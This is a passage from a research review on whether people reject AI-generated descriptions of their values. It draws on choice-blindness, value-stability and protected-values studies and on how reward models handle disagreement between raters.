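Some participants had to say whether they agreed with the description they read. Of the 67 who read that they cared more about life expectancy, 49 (73%) agreed, as did 46 (69%) of the 67 who read that they cared more about dependents. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the two groups should have held similar values. If everyone had accepted only the description that matched a firm view of their own, the two rates would add up to about 100%. They add up to 142%, which suggests that at least 42% of people would have agreed with whichever description they read, although the two contradict each other.

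On the same figures, at most 27% of people would have rejected both descriptions, because only 27% rejected the more popular one. Chan and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is rough. The groups were small, and the counts for the life expectancy group add up to 67 people, although the paper lists only 60. People who reject both descriptions might still accept a third.

Participants who disagreed with the AI's description of their values tended to choose against it. Those who denied caring more about dependents chose the longer-lived patient 81% of the time, while those who denied caring more about life expectancy did so only 19% of the time. This looks like reactance, which the researchers had expected from some people, but participants may simply have sorted themselves by values they already held. Someone who already favoured life expectancy would reject the dependents description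 as wrong and then choose as they would have anyway. On average, people who read the dependents description and said whether they agreed chose the longer-lived patient 49% of the time, close to the 45% among people who read no description. Chan and colleagues urge caution about this result.

### Defending answers they never gave

A description of someone's values can also seem to come from that person. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated current issues from the Swedish news. On the first page of the questionnaire, which was attached to a clipboard, some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the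 clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should.

The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two that the researchers had reversed. Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness". The researchers also gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. At least once, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion so clearly that all three raters agreed on which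 side they were arguing.

Some of these opinions were strong. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People caught reversals of strong opinions more often, but still missed 31% of those where they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Politically active people were better at noticing a reversed answer about a current issue than one about a general principle. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

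Some participants may have noticed and said nothing out of politeness. The researchers tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit and promising not to judge anyone's opinions, and at the end they asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed wrong. People who corrected an answer usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may be more flexible about moral questions than they appear, but do not conclude that participants who made no corrections had no real opinions.

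Choice blindness also occurs outside morality. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the photograph they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to like the swapped option more. Chan and colleagues cite research in which false feedback about people's political opinions had an especially lasting effect when people explained the position attributed to them.

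These results fit reactance, because a person who believes an answer is their own has nobody to resist. They also suggest that consultation is a less safe way to check a specification than it seems. If a hospital's software tells a patient "this is what you said last time" and asks her to explain it, she may defend a statement she never made, and defending it could change what she thinks. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the software was right.

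### Control over the system

Armstrong thought that someone who objects to having values imposed might accept them after helping to write them. The closest evidence is about forecasts rather than values. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict outcomes such as students' test scores, using either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. People chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly.

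If descriptions of values work the same way, letting patients edit a draft would reduce many objections. But very little control was enough in these experiments, so a designer could win acceptance by letting patients change a few unimportant words. Predicting other people's exam results is also much less personal than reading an account of one's own values, so someone who isn't bothered by a bad forecast might still care a good deal about being described badly.

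People also behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of $1 to $6. Players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, and they continued to do so after the researchers told them that the AI was no longer learning from their choices.

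A player who would normally take $2 may refuse it in order to teach the AI to be fair. Similarly, a patient might tolerate a clumsy description of her values in private but reject it if she knows that the software will learn from her answer, because she is thinking of the patients who come after her. Her objection would express a value about how the software should treat people in general, and a system would be wrong to take it as a fact about her own treatment.

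People can also treat a machine differently because it is a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games of trust, cooperation, coordination and bargaining, and in all of them their choices led to lower payoffs when their partner was an AI. If people reacted similarly to descriptions of their values, they could respond better to a nurse than to software that used exactly the same words.

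### A month with a chatbot

The study closest to Armstrong's imagined case is *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026). The researchers asked 20 people to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot designed to behave like a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values, and people talked about their jobs, food, games and worries, sending 159 messages each on average. They also filled in a standard 57-question survey covering 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and security. An AI model then inferred their values from the conversations, and the researchers showed them the results in a long interview.

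First, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that it was accurate. Some were struck by connections they hadn't noticed, but others thought the map gave too much weight to whatever they had happened to talk about.

Next, participants read the AI's answers, written in their name, to five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society. They rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced it. On the three questions participants wrote themselves, answers based on their conversations averaged 4.8, and answers from a character with opposite views averaged 2.3. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.7, in part because some people found them pleasant and general enough to suit anybody. This resembles the Forer effect, and it makes a middling score weak evidence of whether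 the AI has understood someone.

Finally, the AI filled in the values survey as it thought each person would. Participants saw two unlabelled charts, one from their own answers and one from the AI's, and chose the one that better represented them. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the AI's. Of the five, one had misread some survey questions. Another thought Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that on a second try she would answer more boldly, as the AI had. A third found the AI did well on questions where his answer depended on the circumstances. People who preferred their own chart often said they had shown Day only part of themselves.

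The AI's answers matched people's own exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Someone rolling a die would land within one point of a given answer between a third and half of the time, so the AI was better than chance but still made many mistakes. The interviews explored some of the larger differences:

| What the survey asked about | AI's score | Own score | The person's response |
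|---|---|---|---|
| Being wealthy | 2 | 5 | The AI had cited his cheap kebab lunch, which he found forced |
| Never being shamed | 6 | 3 | She was shy, but did not care much what others thought of her |
| Having power over people | 5 | 2 | He liked provoking interesting reactions, but did not want control |
| Caring for nature | 2 | 6 | He thought his talk of meditation should have counted |
| Caring for nature | 2 | 5 | She thought the low score was fair, since she did little for the cause |
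| Living in a secure, stable country | 2 | 5 | He came to agree that he did not think about it |

The first four people objected to particular mistakes. The AI had relied on a trivial detail, confused two motives, exaggerated, or missed a connection. A better description might have satisfied them, and none of their objections was a refusal to let a machine describe their values.

The last two people moved towards the AI's view, which is more worrying. The man who valued a secure country had never discussed the subject with Day, and the AI had inferred from his silence that he didn't care about it. When he read its explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. He may have learned something about himself or given in to a fluent argument. Yun and colleagues warn that a smooth explanation can lead people to accept a position that isn't their own. The woman's case is also unclear, because people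 can care about things they do little to help.

Some participants were uneasy about the AI knowing so much, whether or not it was right. One said Day had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background. Seventeen of the 20 were concerned about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. These concerns are closer to the objection in Armstrong's 2019 agenda, because someone can think a description is accurate and still not want anyone to have it. But this reluctance depends on who would see the profile. One participant was comfortable sharing her emotions with an AI as long as nothing could identify her.

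By the end, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI can understand human values. The study cannot show how common this view is, or how common refusal is, because the participants were all in their twenties and the researchers had recruited them through personal and professional contacts. They had also agreed to chat with a bot for several weeks for about $84, and someone who hates the idea of a machine analysing their values would probably have declined.

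### How to test for constant rejection

Chan's participants each read only one kind of description, so a person who rejected it might have accepted another. Hall's participants believed they were explaining their own answers. Yun's participants saw many descriptions, but they had to choose between two charts even if they disliked both. Their ratings measured how well an answer resembled them, not how much they minded it. To find a person who objects to every description, researchers would have to show the same person many different ones and measure how strongly the person objected to each.

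Researchers could begin with a values survey like the one Yun and colleagues used, and write three descriptions from each person's answers: one accurate, one saying the opposite, and one vague enough to fit anybody. Each participant would also write their own description, which software would later read back to them. The accurate description would sometimes come from software and sometimes from a nurse, and participants could sometimes edit it. Some sessions would include no description, because constant rejection in the strict sense includes objecting equally to being left alone.

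After each session, participants would rate how accurate the description was and, separately, how strongly they objected to it. The second rating could use questions like those in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, which asked whether a message had pressured people or tried to make a decision for them, and whether it had irritated them. Separate ratings would help to distinguish someone who thinks a description is wrong from someone who thinks it is right and resents it.

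Suppose participants rate their objections from 0 to 10. Four kinds of people might give the following ratings, which are illustrative:

| | Accurate, from software | Opposite, from software | Accurate, from a nurse | Self-written, read back by software | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to mistakes | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Objects to software writing the description | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
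| Objects to every description | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Objects whatever happens | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only the person in the last row shows constant rejection in the strict sense. If researchers had compared just the two descriptions from software, they could not have distinguished that person from the one in the third row.

Real ratings would be noisier. If one person's repeated ratings of the same thing have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, researchers need about 18 ratings per condition to estimate the difference between two conditions to within a point either way, or 90 ratings per person for five conditions. They would need several descriptions of each kind so that people could not just repeat a number they remembered. Spreading the sessions over a few months would also show whether the objection lasts, which other researchers have studied by repeating the same kidney choices.

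Someone who rates their objection to every description a 10 may object to some more than others but have no room on the scale to show it. Researchers could give participants some money and let them pay to have descriptions deleted. Someone who pays $5 to delete one description and $1 to delete another objects more to the first. Other participants may give the same number every time because they aren't reading. To detect them, researchers could include plain facts, such as the person's correct age. Someone who objects to their own age as strongly as to an account of their values is either not paying attention or objecting to the study as a whole.

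Recruitment is the hardest problem, because researchers would have to tell people in advance that software will describe their values, and those who object most may then leave. The researchers could record how many leave and ask why, but could not press anyone to stay. The test could therefore find constant objectors among the people who take part, but would probably underestimate how many there are.

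## Repeated surveys: how stable value judgements are

If someone objects less to a description of her values this month than she did last month, she may have changed her mind, or her answers may vary a little each time she is asked. To tell which, researchers need to know how much people's answers vary when their views haven't changed. Several have asked the same people the same questions again after days, weeks or years.

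### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognize. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

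In one difficult pair, patient A had waited five years, would gain 10 years of life from the kidney and had an elderly dependant. Patient B had waited three years, would gain 20 years of life and had no dependants. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

For each pair, the researchers calculated how often each person chose the patient they usually chose. The average was at least 99% on easy pairs and between 86% and 90% on pairs that divided people, so 10 to 14% of answers on the divisive pairs went against the person's usual choice. (The range in the paper's abstract is 10 to 18%.) In the second study, only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

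These percentages make people look steadier than they are. If someone chooses A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers have a 24% chance of conflicting. Even a person who decides by tossing a coin will score about 59% on average over 20 showings, because one patient usually gets more than half the choices by luck.

Even so, 86% is far above 59%. The group split almost evenly over the difficult pair, but most of its members had a fairly clear preference. They were closer to the two camps in the earlier example of a hundred raters than to the group that picked at random.

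People changed their answers most often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each detail, then added up the weights for each patient. In the second study's contested cases, people were more consistent when the two totals were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not explain the changes. For the difficult pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving can choose differently on different days without any change in their values, though the choice still matters a great deal to the patients.

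*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* also reports how often two models trained on participants' answers would choose the same patient. In the second study, models of the same person, each trained on a different day's session, agreed 80% of the time. Models of different people, each trained on all of one person's sessions, agreed 73% of the time. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with their past selves than with strangers, because the models of different people had the advantage of more training data. The 80% figure is also closer to full consistency than it seems. When the researchers simulated someone who followed fixed rules perfectly, models of that person's sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

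### Learning or noise?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions. They described each patient by eight details and showed the six repeated pairs twice per session. These ranged from the easiest pairs, where seven details favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four favoured each. On average, 6 to 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, and people were less consistent on pairs with more trade-offs.

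The figures come from 404 people who finished at least three sessions. Another 823 passed the attention checks but dropped out before then. If people who found the task annoying or answered casually were more likely to drop out, the true rate of wavering is higher than reported.

Keswani and colleagues sorted people by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how well models of their successive sessions agreed. The 147 people who were steady on both measures relied more and more on whichever detail mattered most to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many details but changed how much weight they gave each.

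Models trained on one person's choices and tested on other choices by the same person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group than the single-person models did. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group also increased with the time since training.

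Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone goes against her usual choice 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time. But noise alone would not explain the increase over time, because it would cause as many errors immediately after training as a week later. Some of these people probably changed how they decided.

Keswani and colleagues call such a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, experience with the problem or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from tiredness, wandering attention or a cognitive bias. A system should learn from legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. But the steady group's growing reliance on one detail could be either. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier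 answers are. Their choices alone do not show which, so the researchers want future systems to collect people's reasons as well. Reasons would help, but people can give fluent reasons for answers they never gave, as they did in the experiments on choice blindness.

Asking a third time partly checks whether people changed their minds for good reasons, because someone who did should keep her new view. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20% of people switched sides when they answered again about a week later. After another week, most of the changes had not lasted, and people who had switched once were more likely to switch again. Fewer than a fifth of the switches came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds. Most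 of these changes therefore look arbitrary, though people may not always notice what has changed their minds.

*Moral framing effects within subjects*, by the same two researchers, argues that studies showing each person only one version of a question cannot accurately measure how much wording affects moral judgements. The same problem arises when measuring whether people's rejection of a description depends on who gives it. If 30% of one group rejects a description from software and 20% of another group rejects it from a nurse, presumably at least 10% of people care who gives it. The share could be much larger if some people would reject it only from the nurse, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

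### Values over twelve years

A choice between two patients is a judgement about one case. Psychologists who study broader values mostly use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as achievement and power, are next to each other, while conflicting ones, such as security and stimulation, are on opposite sides.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of these values seven times. For each value, they ranked participants by how much importance each person gave it, and checked how far people kept their places. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed places, and 0 that the old and new rankings were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44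 over the full twelve years.

Neither correlation is very high, but the drop from 0.53 to 0.44 is small. If each survey's answers depended only on the previous survey's, so that every change carried forward, the correlation would fall over the six steps to 0.53 to the sixth power, or about 0.02. The much higher actual figure suggests that most of the movement between surveys was temporary and that people kept returning to much the same positions.

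Younger adults changed more. The twelve-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby Boomers. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of their own values at the beginning and the end. That correlation averaged 0.61, partly because nearly everyone puts kindness above power. A three-year study of adolescents by Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel, *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, found a correlation of 0.66 for people's whole ranking and 0.45 for how it differed from the typical ranking. Designers of a system meant to learn what sets one patient apart from others should expect stability closer to the lower figure.

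In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that values tended to be more stable the more important they were to a person. Personality traits did not show this pattern. A description based on a patient's two or three main values would therefore stay accurate longer than one that ranked all her minor concerns.

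However, these studies could not have found a constant objector. Lake and colleagues repeatedly showed people five values and asked which was the most important and which the least, but people could not answer "none of these". Leijen and colleagues tracked each value relative to the person's average across all nine, so someone who marked every value down by a point would have the same relative scores as before. Researchers have good reason to use these methods, since most people call nearly every value important, but the methods remove a general objection, just as comparing two answers does. The people who remained in the Australian study also cared more about following rules than those who left, so the sample may have lost some of its most reluctant members.

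### Settled or still updating?

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey devised a test for whether people's attitudes change in lasting ways. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), they applied it to the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years.

Suppose the survey asks a woman whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. On a scale from 1 to 4, she answers 2 the first time and 4 the second time. If her view is settled, both answers are temporary departures from a usual position, and the best guess for her third answer is their average, 3. If she keeps updating, something has moved her to 4 and she will start from there, so the best guess is 4. Two interviews can't distinguish these possibilities, but a third can:

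expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

The procedure estimates α, β and φ from everyone's answers. If views are settled, the first two answers are equally useful for predicting the third, and φ is 0.5. If people update, the second answer is more useful and φ rises towards 1. β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. It is close to 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if there is little random variation. The constant α accounts for any shift shared by everyone.

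Kiley and Vaisey analysed answers to 183 survey questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed, but they fitted the idea that people have settled views better than the idea that people keep updating them. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour such as attending church, and on high-profile issues. A later analysis used a different statistical model on more than 500 questions from the same survey and found even stronger evidence for settled views.

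The test tends to make views look more settled than they are. If the woman ticked 4 by mistake, her first answer will help predict her third even if she updates her views, and φ will move towards 0.5. But a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even though most people's changes are small and temporary. The test therefore gives evidence of whether lasting change occurs, but not of how many people change.

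Four years may also be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagree partly because they have focused on whether people change instead of how much. Its revised abstract gives the general conclusion that some people make large shifts, but lasting change in most attitudes and values is uncommon during adulthood. This suggests that a hospital that asked every patient again each month would mostly record noise, and that asking again after a serious diagnosis or the birth of a child would be more worthwhile.

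### People who say no to everything

People can give the same answer in repeated surveys without having a stable opinion on the question. Someone who disagrees with every statement, whatever it says, would look perfectly consistent in Kiley and Vaisey's test. Psychologists have studied such people since at least 1960, when Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston published *Yeasayers and Naysayers*. They gave students hundreds of statements on varied subjects and found that some tended to agree and others to disagree, whatever the subject. They thought this reflected personality, with yeasayers acting readily on impulse and naysayers holding back.

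Researchers separate the habit from an opinion by including statements with opposite meanings. For example, a survey might include "I like it when software describes my values" and "I dislike it when software describes my values", each with a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a simple model, two things move an answer away from the midpoint of 3. The person's opinion pushes the two answers in opposite directions, and their habit pushes both the same way.

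answer to the statement = 3 + opinion + habit

answer to its reversal = 3 − opinion + habit

The average of the two answers is therefore 3 + habit, and half the difference between them is the opinion.

| | "I like it" | "I dislike it" | Opinion | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the software | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Says no to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Some of each | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

These three people would look identical if they had answered only the first statement. Researchers use many pairs, on different subjects, because one pair could easily mislead them. Lake and colleagues made a similar correction in their personality questionnaire, in which half the statements about each trait pointed one way and half the other. They subtracted each person's average over all 60 answers before calculating that person's trait scores.

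The method works only if the statements are true opposites, and many are not. Someone can reject both "Software should decide my treatment" and "Software should play no part in my treatment" without contradicting themselves. Leonard Rorer raised this problem in *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965), which argued that psychologists had little good evidence for yeasaying and naysaying as traits.

Later studies with more varied questions gave better evidence. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave people two questionnaires with different questions, a year apart. They found that styles of answering, including a tendency to disagree, had a substantial stable component. Because the questions differed, people's memory of their earlier answers could not explain this result. Wetzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2016), in *The Stability of Extreme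 Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, attributed roughly half of the differences in people's response styles at a given time to lasting traits. They studied the tendencies to agree and to choose the ends of the scale, so their result is only indirect evidence about the tendency to disagree.

This is the closest surveys come to constant rejection, and it supports part of the idea. Some people are more inclined than others to say no, whatever the question, and they stay that way for years. But a naysayer only disagrees more often than other people, can still agree with many statements, and doesn't disagree equally strongly with everything. Ticking "disagree" also takes no effort and need not express any resentment. And these surveys cover opinions in general, so they don't show whether anyone would reject every description of their own values, or whether such a person would mind less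 if the system left them alone.

The usual correction would also hide a consistent objection. Suppose a woman rejects both "You care more about your health than your family" and "You care more about your family than your health", because she objects to anyone telling her what she cares about. The formula would treat her as having no opinion and a strong habit of saying no, so subtracting the habit would discard her objection. Researchers could avoid this by checking how she responds to statements about other subjects. If she also rejects statements about the weather and their reversals, she probably has a habit of disagreeing, but if she rejects only descriptions of herself, she is objecting to them.

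Yeasaying, the habit of agreeing with whatever one is asked, could partly explain why so many people in the kidney experiment by Chan and colleagues accepted made-up descriptions of their values. A hospital that shows a patient a draft description of her values and asks "Is this right?" will get the same habitual agreement. It would do better to show her two opposing drafts, as long as she can also reject both.

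### Values that people refuse to trade

Other people, such as a patient who refuses every blood transfusion, say no to only one thing but say that nothing could change their minds. In their 1997 paper *Protected Values*, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the title phrase for such commitments, which people say they would not trade for any benefit, however large.

Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who claimed to hold a protected value would often accept violating it if the harm was small or unlikely enough and the benefit large enough. Asking people to think of exceptions to their rule also made them less likely to call it absolute. Someone who says that no forest should ever be cut down may not have considered a single tree that blocks the road to a hospital.

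On this evidence, a system should not treat "never" as an infinite penalty. An infinite penalty would also make even a one-in-a-billion risk of violating the value outweigh any benefit. But the result does not show that the person was insincere. She may have meant her rule for ordinary cases, and a system that used one far-fetched exception to argue that any value can be traded away would misinterpret her.

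Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people can object to someone even considering a trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they described a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People condemned him if he thought about it for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two children's lives, people respected him more for thinking it over. Asking a patient how much money would make up for a violation of her deepest commitment risks the same condemnation. Letting people pay to delete descriptions of themselves, as in the proposed test for constant rejection, might offend the very people who object most.

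Offering people money to compromise can even make them more opposed. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, surveyed Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about imaginary peace deals that required concessions on issues many of them considered sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money or another material benefit made people who considered the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. People who did not consider it sacred did not react this way. Among those who did, opposition fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession, even though it brought them no material benefit. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*, found a similar backlash among a minority of Iranians who considered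 the programme sacred.

Baron and Leshner's results are compatible with these findings. They changed how large or likely the violation was, whereas Ginges and his co-authors kept the violation the same and changed what people would get for it. A person may tolerate a tiny risk to something sacred and still feel insulted by an offer to buy it. The participants also differed. Answering an abstract question in an experiment takes much less commitment than being in a conflict over one's home. None of these studies shows how long a particular person would go on refusing.

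The objection in the peace surveys varies in strength, but in the opposite direction from what a simple system would expect. Suppose a policy is worth 6 to someone before subtracting 4 for her objection to it, which leaves a total of 2. The system adds a payment worth 1 and expects the total to rise to 3. If the payment offends her and her objection grows to 7, the total falls to 0. A system that has learned only from people who respond to money in the usual way may then offer her more and make things worse.

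## Training experiments: what reward models do with disagreement

A system can't learn about objections that its training data has no way to record. For example, if people can only choose between two answers, no training method can reveal that some of them wanted neither.

### What comparisons and ratings record

As the Bradley-Terry formula implies, a dislike of strength c that falls equally on both answers cancels out of a comparison:

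(r(a) − c) − (r(b) − c) = r(a) − r(b)

A rater may also find both answers so bad that she doesn't care which one wins, but she still has to pick one, and her pick counts as a vote for it. Suppose a fifth of raters pick at random for this reason, while 80% of the others prefer answer a. The overall share choosing a falls from 80% to 74%, and the score difference inferred with the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The objectors make everyone else's preference look weaker than it is, though they don't change which answer comes first. A "neither is acceptable" button would distinguish them from people who like both answers equally.

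Raters using an absolute scale can record that both answers are bad. But a low rating may reflect a bad answer, a strict rater or a general objection to chatbots. Subtracting each rater's average, as in the values surveys, removes the effects of both strictness and general objections. To separate the two, researchers could have the same people rate answers that they know a person wrote. If someone gives a chatbot's answers 2 out of 5 and equally good human answers 4, strictness alone doesn't explain the difference.

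Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected absolute ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness. The researchers screened for people who gave the same rating on all five scales, because someone who strongly agrees that an answer is both toxic and helpful has probably not read it. Reversed statements in surveys work the same way. The check would catch someone who disagrees with every statement out of habit, but not someone who reads carefully and rates every answer toxic and unhelpful.

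Training can still discard information in such ratings. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that Ali and colleagues tested, scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, four answers that score 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 end up with −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Four answers that score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1 end up with the same numbers. GRPO therefore pushes the model as strongly towards the best of four terrible answers as towards the best of four good ones.

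### Separating disagreement from noise

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) reports that raters disagree on 39% of the examples in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000. In both datasets, some raters like long answers and others don't. Disagreements in MultiPref also arise from unclear requests and safety refusals, and those in HelpSteer2 from format and personal taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such disagreements by cause and concludes that developers are wrong to treat them as simple noise. But few of these causes sound like moral conflict, since two people who disagree about bullet points may share all their deeper values.

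In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a three-step method for separating stable opinions from noise. They studied classifiers, such as programs that flag toxic comments, which developers usually test against the majority vote of several raters.

1. Estimate how often a rater's label differs from the one that rater would usually give. Without repeated questions, the rate has to come from a statistical estimate.
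2. Use that rate to work back from the recorded labels to the raters' stable opinions.
3. Compare the classifier's prediction with each rater's stable opinion, instead of with the majority vote.

A simplified formula shows how the second step can work when there are two labels:

stable share = (recorded share − error rate) / (1 − 2 × error rate)

If 30% of raters call a comment toxic and the error rate is 10%, the stable share is 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. If only 10% call it toxic, the stable share is zero, because random errors alone would produce that many votes. A classifier that calls the first comment harmless is right by majority vote, but a quarter of the raters will consistently think it is wrong.

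Gordon and colleagues found that the correction made a large difference. On one toxicity task, a standard measure of the classifier's performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This measure is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The estimate depends on an accurate error rate. In the kidney experiments, people were less consistent when a choice was close, so an average rate for a whole dataset will be too low for its hardest cases. If the rate for the comment above is really 20%, the stable share is 17% instead of 25%, and some of the apparent dissenters were just unsure.

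More recent methods use the uncertainty when training the chatbot. Pan and colleagues turn each judgement into a number, such as 0.7 for "A is slightly better" and 0.1 for "B is clearly better". They combine the numbers into a measure of how strongly the group favours A, and the training adjusts the chatbot less when opinion is nearly evenly divided. When estimating the group's consensus, the method gives no weight to raters too far from it. With judgements of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the first round excludes the last rater. A later step ranks raters by closeness to the consensus and weights them by rank, so the dissenter may regain some influence, depending on the settings.

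On examples where raters disagree, Pan and colleagues give a model its best score when it predicts a 50% chance for each answer. This scoring discourages false confidence, but it again treats undecided raters the same as two firm camps. It also penalizes a model that correctly predicts a stable 70–30 split.

### One reward model for mixed raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what an ordinary reward model does when raters disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, what the rater was trying to judge and any random error.

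The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Answers about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, matter a great deal to students who need the money and slightly annoy everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the students have low incomes. An answer about the grant is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to each of the others, while an answer without it is worth 0 to everybody. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if all the students choose the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves out the grant, and the reward model scores the answer that mentions it 1.39 points lower. The result would be the same if that answer were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not by how much.

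Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

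| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

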